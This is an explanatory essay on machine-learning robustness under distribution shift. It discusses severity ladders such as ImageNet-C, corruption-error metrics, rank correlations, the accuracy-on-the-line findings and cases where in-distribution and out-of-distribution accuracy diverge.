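# Does robustness under mild distribution shift predict robustness under stronger shifts?

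## What makes one shift stronger than another, and what would count as prediction?

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is used on. Suppose a car's software learned to spot other vehicles from pictures taken on clear days. In light snow, a few flakes cross the picture and the software occasionally misses a car. In heavy snow, the flakes hide whole outlines and the lens begins to clog. Both conditions are shifts of the same kind away from the clear-day pictures, and heavy snow is the stronger one. Developers tend to have plenty of pictures from light snow and few from blizzards, so they test on light snow. If the software passes, people call it robust, meaning that it keeps working although its inputs have changed. How much anyone can infer from that test about performance in a blizzard is a separate question.

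The formal definition is short. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the right answer, and compare the joint distribution of the two in training, $P_{tr}(X,Y)$, with the one at test time, $P_{te}(X,Y)$. A shift occurs whenever

$$P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y).$$

Test data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID); all other test data are out-of-distribution (OOD). This definition covers snow on a lens, a recommender system trained on American users and used in other countries, and a model trained on photographs that has to recognise paintings. It does not measure the size of a shift, only whether the two distributions differ. Yu and colleagues therefore insist that anyone studying OOD performance must state which types and degrees of shift they are considering, because no model can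 cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

### Degrees within one kind of shift

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, take one type of shift at a time, such as noise added to pictures of digits, and number the test sets by degree, with 0 for clean data and higher numbers for stronger shifts. Any numbers that keep this order will do, so degree 4 is stronger than degree 2 but not necessarily twice as strong, and the steps between degrees need not be equal. One model is more robust than another *to a given degree* if it is more accurate on the test set with that number.

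The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) has a ladder like this for snow. It holds winter drives by a car with eight cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that records its surroundings as a cloud of points. The dataset grades each drive by the number of points that a snowflake filter removed from the cloud near the car: 25 to 249 for light snow, 250 to 499 for medium, 500 to 749 for heavy and 750 to 1,500 for extreme.

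That count ranks the drives by snow in the air, but other conditions can change with it. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar-based car detectors on the Canadian drives and on a set with heavier snow from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The detectors performed better as the snow got heavier. Filtering the falling snow out of the Michigan data raised scores by 6.72% on average, so the flakes did hurt detection, but the upward trend across snow levels remained. Cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more laser points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos hypothesize that settled snow enlarges a car's surface and scatters the beam back better.

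Different kinds of shift can be ranked by strength only with a further measure, and the measures disagree. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) damaged images in ten ways, at five levels each. They recorded two standard measures of image similarity, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel) and SSIM (structural similarity, which compares local patterns). On both, a lower number means a bigger change. The last column below gives the accuracy of one of their classifiers, which gets 70% of clean images right.

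| Damage | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, level 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 56% |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 18.0 | 0.47 | 14% |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Patch masking, level 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% |

The lightest fog changes an image more than the heaviest motion blur according to PSNR, but less according to SSIM (both measure image similarity). The classifier is far more accurate on the foggy images. Patch masking (blacking out a large block of the picture) changes an image more than JPEG compression by both measures, yet compression reduces the classifier's accuracy much more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that severity levels can be compared only within one type of damage.

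*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) places corruptions on a continuous scale of visual change based on human perception, which at least gives fog and blur a common unit. Shifts can also be measured by the statistical distance between data sets, but this can be a very misleading guide to how a shift affects a model's error. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested traffic forecasters and measured each shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance, roughly the average amount by which readings have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In one network of road sensors, the distance was 142.2 for the change from peak to off-peak hours and 55.1 for the change from weekdays to weekends. Yet the error of Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, was 33.7% lower off-peak and 28.6% higher at weekends.

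Chronos-2 rescales each stretch of input by its own mean and spread before it forecasts, then undoes the rescaling. Adding a constant $b$ to all the readings, past and future, therefore shifts the forecast by $b$ too and leaves the error exactly the same. The distance between the old and new readings is $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large.

Defining a shift's strength by how much accuracy a model loses, rather than by an external measure, makes strength depend on the model. Heavy snow would then be a milder shift than light snow for Yang and Bos's detectors. This definition also makes the question about prediction partly circular, because a ranking of shifts by one model's errors cannot neutrally test whether that model does worse under stronger shifts.

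### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

An artificial ladder avoids the trouble with real snow, because the same pictures appear on every rung and only the damage changes. The standard one is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. (A first version had appeared in 2018 under the title *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*.) They wrote programs for 15 corruptions:

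- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 damaged versions of the image set. The paper describes the range as "negligible to pulverizing". Models are supposed to train on ordinary images and not on these corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. Developers can tune on four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

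To compare models, Hendrycks and Dietterich boil the five levels down to one number per corruption. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, serves only as a baseline for difficulty. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does, so dividing by AlexNet's errors makes the errors under each more comparable before they are averaged. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. According to the paper that introduced this measure, "any baseline will do", and *From Code to Field* (2025), which tests classifiers of mango-leaf disease, divides by the errors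 of a newer network, ResNet-101.

A model can score well here just because it makes few errors to begin with. The relative version takes that head start away by subtracting the error on clean images at every level:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

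Mean corruption error and its relative version can rank two networks in opposite orders. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mean corruption error is 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mean corruption error is 105.0%, slightly above AlexNet's 100%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more from its clean-image rate than AlexNet's does.

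### Two models with the same corruption error

Both formulas add up the five severities, which can hide how a model's error changes from mild to severe corruption. This invented example shows the share of images that two models get wrong under one corruption.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 200 |
| Model B | 25% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 55% | 200 |

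The sums are equal, so the corruption errors are equal whatever the baseline. But A is better at severities 1 to 3 and B is better at 4 and 5, so their robustness curves, which plot accuracy against severity, cross between 3 and 4. This crossing is called a rank reversal. A developer who had tested only at severity 1 would pick A, which at severity 5 gets 25 more images wrong per hundred than B.

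The relative version doesn't help much. Suppose A gets 5% of clean images wrong and B gets 15% wrong. Subtracting five times the clean error leaves 175 for A and 125 for B, so B now looks better, mainly because its clean error is higher. The relative score still doesn't show where A and B cross.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, so adding the five severity levels with equal weight also assumes that all five are equally common. If 80% of the images in some application had damage of severity 1 and the other levels made up 5% each, A would get 17.5% wrong and B 28.75%. If the 80% were at severity 5 instead, A would get 70% wrong and B 51.25%. Li and colleagues make the related complaint that quite different patterns of failure can produce identical results when scores aggregate over degrees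 of shift, or when an evaluation has just one clean and one shifted test set.

### Four things that "predict" could mean

The question of whether mild-shift robustness predicts strong-shift robustness can be read in four ways, and the answers can differ for the same set of models. Below, $E_f(s)$ is the error of model $f$ at severity $s$ of one corruption.

*Does a model's accuracy under mild shift forecast its own accuracy under strong shift?* A's error goes from 10% under mild shift to 80% under strong shift, and B's from 25% to 55%, so the mild figure alone would have been a poor guide. Error can be predictable even when the models are fragile. If every model's error tripled between severity 1 and severity 5, the mild result would forecast the strong one perfectly.

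*Do the models keep their order?* This question concerns only how the models rank by accuracy, not how accurate each one is. The ranking could stay the same even if every model lost an unpredictable amount of accuracy.

*How much does one lose by choosing on mild data?* Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest error under mild shift. The loss is

$$L = E_{\hat f}(\text{strong}) - \min_f E_f(\text{strong}),$$

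which is $80 - 55 = 25$ points in the invented example. It is zero whenever the winner stays the winner, however much the models below it shuffle, and it is small when the models are close together. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects in damaged images, has a case where mild data give little reason to choose either way. Its authors score models by how well the predicted outline of an object overlaps the true one, from 0 to 1. Two of the models are nearly level under Gaussian noise at severities 1 and 2. The wrong pick between them costs about one point at severity 5 of that noise (0.466 against 0.477), and 12.3 points at severity 5 of motion blur (0.439 against 0.562).

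*Does an improvement made under mild shift carry over?* Answering this requires comparing a model with an altered version of itself. If extra training had turned B into A, it would have gained 15 points at severity 1 and lost 25 at severity 5. Even when the ranking stays the same, a 15-point gain may shrink to one point under stronger shift, and a developer who paid for the training would want to know that.

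The traffic study by Bishi and colleagues shows that the four questions can have different answers in real data. It compares weekdays with weekends, not mild shifts with strong ones, so it can show that the questions are distinct, but not how they are answered as a shift grows. In one sensor network, PEMS-BAY, Chronos-2's error was about half as large on weekends as on weekdays, so its weekday error predicted its weekend error poorly. Yet all seven models ranked in the same order on weekdays and weekends.

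In another network, LargeST-SD, the weekday ranking did not hold at weekends. Chronos-2 fell from second place to fifth out of six, and a plain historical average overtook it. A user choosing among the historical average and two pretrained forecasters on weekday validation data would have picked Chronos-2. Its weekend forecasts were off by 26.14 vehicles per quarter of an hour on average, compared with 21.57 for the historical average, a difference of 4.57. The researchers then gave Chronos-2 an adapter, a small module that adjusts the model to each new stretch of data. The adapter cut the loss they were training on by 13.1% on weekdays but raised it by 8.3% at weekends.

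### Measuring whether the order holds

For the question about order, the usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation. Take $n$ models, rank them by accuracy under mild shift and again under strong shift, and let $d_i$ be the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n^3 - n}.$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, $-1$ means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means no tendency either way. The short formula holds only when no two models tie. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives the general definition, which assigns tied models the average of their places and then takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. Bishi and colleagues used a related measure, Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs.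 Their value of 0.333 for six models means that 10 of the 15 pairs kept their order and 5 swapped.

With only two models, $\rho$ must be 1 or $-1$, so the invented example's value of $-1$ is not very informative. Larger pools give a better sense of the scale. *SWE-ABS* (2026) made the tests behind a leaderboard of 30 AI coding agents stricter, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.98 for an earlier, gentler tightening. Assuming no ties, the formula implies that agents typically moved between five and six places at 0.79, and just under two at 0.98. Rankings can therefore change a lot even when the correlation is near 0.8.

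The published ImageNet-C results allow a small worked example of the arithmetic. The example compares performance on clean images with average performance over all severities, so it does not test whether robustness under mild shift predicts robustness under stronger shift.

| Network | Clean error | Rank | Mean corruption error | Rank | $d_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 1 | 76.7 | 1 | 0 |
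| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 2 | 81.6 | 2 | 0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 3 | 88.9 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 4 | 84.7 | 3 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 5 | 93.5 | 5 | 0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 6 | 104.4 | 7 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 7 | 100.0 | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/336 \approx 0.93$. ResNet-50 has the lowest clean error and is also the best on damaged images, so the loss from choosing by clean error is zero.

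Another network from the same paper, DenseNet-121, has a clean error of 25.6% and a mean corruption error of 73.4%. Adding it to the list puts it second on clean images and first on corrupted ones, where ResNet-50 drops to second. The squared differences now sum to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/504$, or about 0.93, exactly the same as before. But choosing by clean error still picks ResNet-50, whose mean corruption error is 3.3 points higher than DenseNet-121's. Spearman's coefficient gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom, while someone deploying a single model cares mostly about the top.

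## When does accuracy under one distribution predict accuracy under another?

The seven networks in the last table ranked in nearly the same order on clean and corrupted images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, for a wide range of shifts. This is the strongest evidence that accuracy under one distribution predicts accuracy under another. But the paper compares unshifted data with shifted data, so it is only indirect evidence on whether robustness to mild shifts predicts robustness to strong ones.

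### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained many models on one distribution, then plotted each model's accuracy on data from a shifted distribution against its accuracy on fresh data from the original one. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, logistic regression, convolutional networks and vision transformers, yet for many pairs of distributions the points lie almost exactly on a line.

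The line is straight only when both axes show the probit transform of accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transform maps 50% to 0 and 84% to about 1. It stretches the ends of the scale without limit, so the step from 98% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 61%. Raw accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight trend in raw accuracies can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues found the trends much more precise on the probit scale.

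The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
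| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photos), pretrained models | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, collected with procedures as close as possible to the originals. STL-10 and CINIC-10 are separate benchmarks with labels compatible with CIFAR-10's.

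A tight line lets us predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, even when accuracy drops under the shift. On these plots, most models fall well below the diagonal where OOD accuracy would equal ID accuracy.

Ordinary tuning moves a model along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy. For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on subsets of between 1% and 80% of the data. The models stayed on the same line each time, with an $R^2$ of 0.99, so a gain in ID accuracy from any of these changes brought a predictable gain in OOD accuracy. Agreement between models can also help predict accuracy without labels. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), estimates based on agreement reached a rank correlation of 0.926 on ImageNet-R,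 a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

Most of this evidence comes from images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with tabular data. One task was to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, with a shift in how patients had been admitted. ID and OOD accuracy correlated at 0.81.

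That number is weaker evidence about model rankings than it looks, because it pools all the tasks. An easy task tends to be easy for every model, before and after the shift. This alone could produce a high correlation even if models ranked randomly within each task. The outliers come from the four tasks where the proportion of "yes" answers changed most. The tuned tree-based baseline lost 11 to 34 points of accuracy on those four tasks and at most 6.3 on the other eleven.

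### Effective robustness

The line offers a better way than the relative corruption error to discount a model's head start on unshifted data. Fit the line to models from ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and call its slope $k$ and its intercept $b$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line would lead one to expect:

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\big(k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b\big).$$

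Miller and colleagues take the term "effective robustness" from earlier work by Rohan Taori and others. If $k = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 95% ID accuracy should get 87.4% on the shifted data. If it gets 90% instead, its effective robustness is 2.6 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. For example, if a ten-class model on this line, with 95% ID and 87.4% OOD accuracy, answers at random half the time, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 48.7%. The line predicts only 33.1% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the modified model has an effective robustness of 15.6 points, even though it makes four times as many errors on shifted data as the original. Miller and colleagues describe this construction and recommend reporting both accuracies.

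Useful models above the line are harder to find. According to Miller and colleagues, earlier tests of adversarial training, data augmentation and several other interventions showed no improvement over ERM on ImageNet-V2, FMoW and a third natural shift. In TableShift, robustness methods, including domain generalisation algorithms (training methods meant to make a model work on data sources it has not seen), narrowed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by lowering ID accuracy. Someone who judged them by the gap alone would call them more robust, even though they did not raise OOD accuracy.

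Pretraining on other data sometimes helps. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both the original and shifted test sets but stayed on the same line as models without pretraining. On iWildCam, they formed a different line. CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, was slightly above the line for CIFAR-10.2 when Miller and colleagues used it without further training.

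Part of such models' advantage seems to come from having already seen the "shifted" kind of picture in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP, when trained on a large web collection of only natural photographs or only renditions, generalised about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. The same test set can therefore be a strong shift for one model and hardly a shift for another, depending on what each was trained on.

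### From two lines to one ranking

Suppose that a mild shift and a strong shift each give a rising line against ID accuracy. If both lines are tight, the models' order under each shift matches their ID order, so the two orders also match each other. A standard inequality shows how tight the lines have to be. Write $r_m$ for the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy under the mild shift, all on the probit scale, and $r_s$ for the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy under the strong shift. The correlation $r_{ms}$ between the two shifted accuracies then satisfies

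$$\left|\,r_{ms} - r_m r_s\,\right| \le \sqrt{(1-r_m^2)(1-r_s^2)}.$$

For a straight-line fit, $R^2$ equals $r^2$, so published values can go directly into the formula. The table uses three of Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 values, including the 0.44 they found for Gaussian noise, one of their exceptions. The labels "mild" and "strong" are only illustrative.

| $R^2$, "mild" shift | $R^2$, "strong" shift | Possible values of $r_{ms}$ |
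|---|---|---|
| 0.995 (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.990 (fog) | 0.985 to 1.00 |
| 0.995 (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.44 (Gaussian noise) | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.12 to 1.00 |

When both linear fits are tight, accuracy under the mild shift must closely predict accuracy under the strong one. The inequality assumes the same models throughout, and Miller and colleagues tested different numbers of models on different shifts, so the exact bounds are illustrative. They report that a linear fit often holds across a family of shifts, as it does for the four natural shifts from CIFAR-10, and they consider it reasonable to expect one for similar shifts after finding it for one shift. But those four test sets aren't ordered from mild to strong, and the expectation depends heavily on what counts as "similar".

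The second row gives less support for relying on mild tests. When accuracy under a mild shift follows ID accuracy as closely along a line as it does on CIFAR-10.1, the mild test ranks the models almost exactly as ID accuracy does. If the strong shift ranks them differently, the mild test gives almost no warning.

When accuracy under each shift follows ID accuracy only loosely, models may deviate from both trend lines in the same way, perhaps because they rely on a cue that both shifts disturb. Accuracy under the mild shift could then predict accuracy under the strong shift better than ID accuracy does. The deviations could also be unrelated or opposed. ID accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so models' accuracy on the two shifted test sets has to be compared directly.

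$R^2$ also depends on how much the models vary in ID accuracy. Suppose a line fits with an $R^2$ of 0.99 across a pool that runs from poor models to excellent ones. If the spread of ID accuracies shrank to a tenth while the scatter around the line stayed the same, the variance explained by the line would fall to a hundredth, and $R^2$ would drop to about 0.50. Developers usually choose among a few good models, where the line helps least. Even for the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, Miller and colleagues conjecture only that the line is right to within one percentage point, so when two models have nearly equal ID accuracy, either can be more accurate on CIFAR-10.1.

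*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) studies a pool of this kind, made up of networks of several architectures trained on CIFAR-10, all with test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The OOD test measured how well a simple classifier built on each network's internal features could distinguish classes the network had never seen, taken from another data set. Conventional measurements on the ID data predicted this only weakly. New classes are a different and probably harder test than CIFAR-10.1, but the narrow range of accuracies would have weakened the correlation anyway.

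### Rankings compared level by level

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) directly compared rankings across degrees of difficulty. They tested how well 525 ImageNet classifiers detect pictures of things outside their thousand known classes. Each classifier's score is the probability that it is more confident on a random picture from a known class than on a random picture from an unknown one, so 0.5 is chance.

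They built 11 levels separately for each classifier. They sorted the unknown classes by the classifier's average confidence on each, from lowest to highest, then slid a window of a thousand classes along the list, stopping at 11 evenly spaced positions. Level 0 holds the classes that are easiest for the classifier to tell from known ones, and level 10 holds the hardest. The viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch butterfly, a known class, is at level 10 for most or all models.

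The table gives Spearman correlations between the rankings of the 525 classifiers.

| Level | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with level 0 | 0.965 | 0.882 | 0.846 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.690 | 0.376 |
| Correlation with the level just below | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.812 |

Model rankings are most similar at adjacent difficulty levels and grow less similar as the levels get further apart. Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model. That seems right over most of the range, but rankings at the easiest level are poor predictors of rankings at the hardest. At level 10, the hardest, detection is close to chance for every model, so the differences between models are smaller, and this may itself change their order.

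Individual models fared very differently within the correlation of 0.376. One vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, came first at every level, so a developer who chose it for its result at level 0 would also have had the best model at level 10. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average over the levels, with its largest advantage at the easy end, but it was below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect that CLIP, which compares pictures with the names of classes, performs poorly when an unknown class, such as "viceroy butterfly", has a similar name to a known one, such as "monarch butterfly".

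The ranking of improvements also changed as the levels got harder. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, helped detection less than pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet did up to level 3, but it helped more at most of the harder levels.

This study measures detection, and the results may not transfer to accuracy. At levels 0 to 8, ImageNet accuracy correlated with detection at between 0.6 and 0.73, but at only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38), and got very slightly worse beyond it (−0.08).

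Another limitation is that the levels are tailored to each model. Most unknown classes appear at every level for at least one model, so two classifiers may be tested on quite different images at level 5. Galil and colleagues can justify the comparison at the hardest level. If model A scores better on its own hardest classes than model B does on B's, then A also beats B on B's hardest classes, because A does at least as well on those as on its own. A similar argument works for level 0, but not for the levels in between. On a benchmark with fixed levels, like ImageNet-C, every model is tested on the same corruptions, including some that happen to suit one model and not another. Tailoring removes some of that mismatch, so I expect reversals to be more common with fixed levels.

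### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' results is Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan their samples differently. The task is to detect whether a small patch contains tumour, and the OOD test images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images, so ID accuracy was nearly useless for predicting OOD accuracy. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and heavy data augmentation only reduced it.

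Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher ID accuracy can even go with lower OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten copies of one network, pretrained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained thousands of last layers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Across the wider range of ID accuracy that these covered, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so selecting models by ID accuracy would have missed the best ones for the new hospital.

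The team found inverse patterns between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, to different extents, on four of five further data sets. The trade-off does not always hold, even on Camelyon17, where methods that use extra knowledge of the task exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments.

Two things may explain why earlier studies reported so few inverse cases. Mania and Sra, in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), proved that under certain conditions models lie closer to a line when the shift is smaller, which suggests that common benchmarks produce tidy lines because they contain only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues add that earlier researchers sampled too narrow a set of models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the conventionally trained models with ten passes, with all ten copies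 together, the inverse pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical streak.

If the mildness explanation is right, the orderly results come from the shifts that are least informative about harsh conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) gives the explanation some support, reporting that the domains in standard domain generalisation benchmarks are poorly separated and may be too easy for large models. Teney and colleagues also point to published results on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where severe shifts gave an inverse pattern. The researchers who published those results found a positive pattern for milder shifts in question answering.

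Teney and colleagues arrange the patterns by size of shift, in an ordering they call informal. Mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones give scattered or inverse patterns, and extreme ones give uniformly low OOD accuracy. This ordering is partly true by definition, since they recognise an extreme shift by the fact that no model does well on it. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because the kind of shift matters. Fog and Gaussian noise come from the same benchmark, but the $R^2$ is 0.990 for fog and 0.44 for Gaussian noise.

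Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, tried shifts of different severity on one task. Six networks learned to classify faces as male or female, and hair colour was the irrelevant feature that changed. In the "marginal" shift, the test faces had hair colours missing from the training set. In the "conditional" shift, hair colour went with one sex in training and with the other in the test. The "joint" shift combined both kinds of change. Hu and colleagues call the joint shift less extreme than the other two, and report that ID and OOD ranks almost coincided under it and barely coincided under the others. Their published accuracies give these figures:

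| Shift | Average relative loss of accuracy | Spearman's $\rho$, ID and OOD ranks | Points lost by choosing on ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal ("extreme") | 10% | 0.66 | 0 |
| Joint ("less extreme") | 30% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Conditional ("extreme") | 71% | −0.03 | 13.4 |

The conditional shift fits the hypothesis that strong shifts destroy rankings, but the other two do not fit it well. The supposedly less extreme joint shift reduced accuracy three times as much as the marginal one, yet preserved the order better. With only six networks, small changes in rank can strongly affect the correlation. DenseNet-121 alone contributes 9 of the 12 in the sum of squared rank differences behind the 0.66. Each shift also had its own training set, and under the conditional shift all six ID accuracies were between 98.7% and 99.8%, so there was little ID order to preserve.

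In the same paper, Hu and colleagues also varied the degree of each shift in steps. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the mix of hair colours changed. When they changed how strongly hair colour was correlated with sex, accuracy fell only slightly at first, then sharply at the last, most extreme steps. A developer who had tested only the early steps would not have foreseen the sharp drop.

Other studies also link weak or curved relationships between ID and OOD accuracy to this kind of misleading cue. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared accuracy on majority and minority groups within a data set and found a moon-shaped curve, which bent more when the training data tied an irrelevant feature more strongly to the answer. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes at test time. Across five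 training runs, worst-group accuracy on ID data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy on OOD data. The similarity between the test and training settings was a much better indicator of OOD performance.

The relation can also reverse while the shift stays the same. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region correlated with the label, and tested them on images without that correlation. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy among networks that fitted the faulty labels perfectly. The relation remained positive, though weaker, among networks that did not fit them perfectly.

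Label noise at that rate is extreme, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits the relation stayed positive when noise was low. More data may not help. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with a simple linear model, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy.

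## Do rankings also change with realistic images, driving data and language models?

The ranking of Galil and colleagues' classifiers changed as the unknown classes became harder to detect. Rankings also change under shifts closer to the conditions in which models are deployed, such as snow, unfamiliar roads and questions with typing errors. These results are harder to interpret because only some of the researchers varied the strength of the shift. The others compared ordinary inputs with altered ones. Like Miller and colleagues' lines, those comparisons are indirect evidence of how rankings change with strength.

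### Generated photographs at graded strengths

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made realistic shifts adjustable by generating the pictures. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps under the guidance of a text. For each object class and each shift they trained an adapter, a small set of numbers to add to the generator's weights. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_a$ for the adapter, the generator runs with

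$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_a,$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the shift. At $s = 0$ it might draw an ordinary husky, and as $s$ grows the same husky stands in more and more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the steps, which largely fix the layout, so the dog keeps roughly the same shape.

The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather or dirty air, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. The benchmark's 192,168 images are split equally among six shift strengths from 0 to 2.5.

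A strong adapter can distort the husky until it no longer looks like one. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filtered the images automatically, comparing each with the name of its class and with its unshifted version. In a user study of the filtered set, about 1% of the images did not show the right class.

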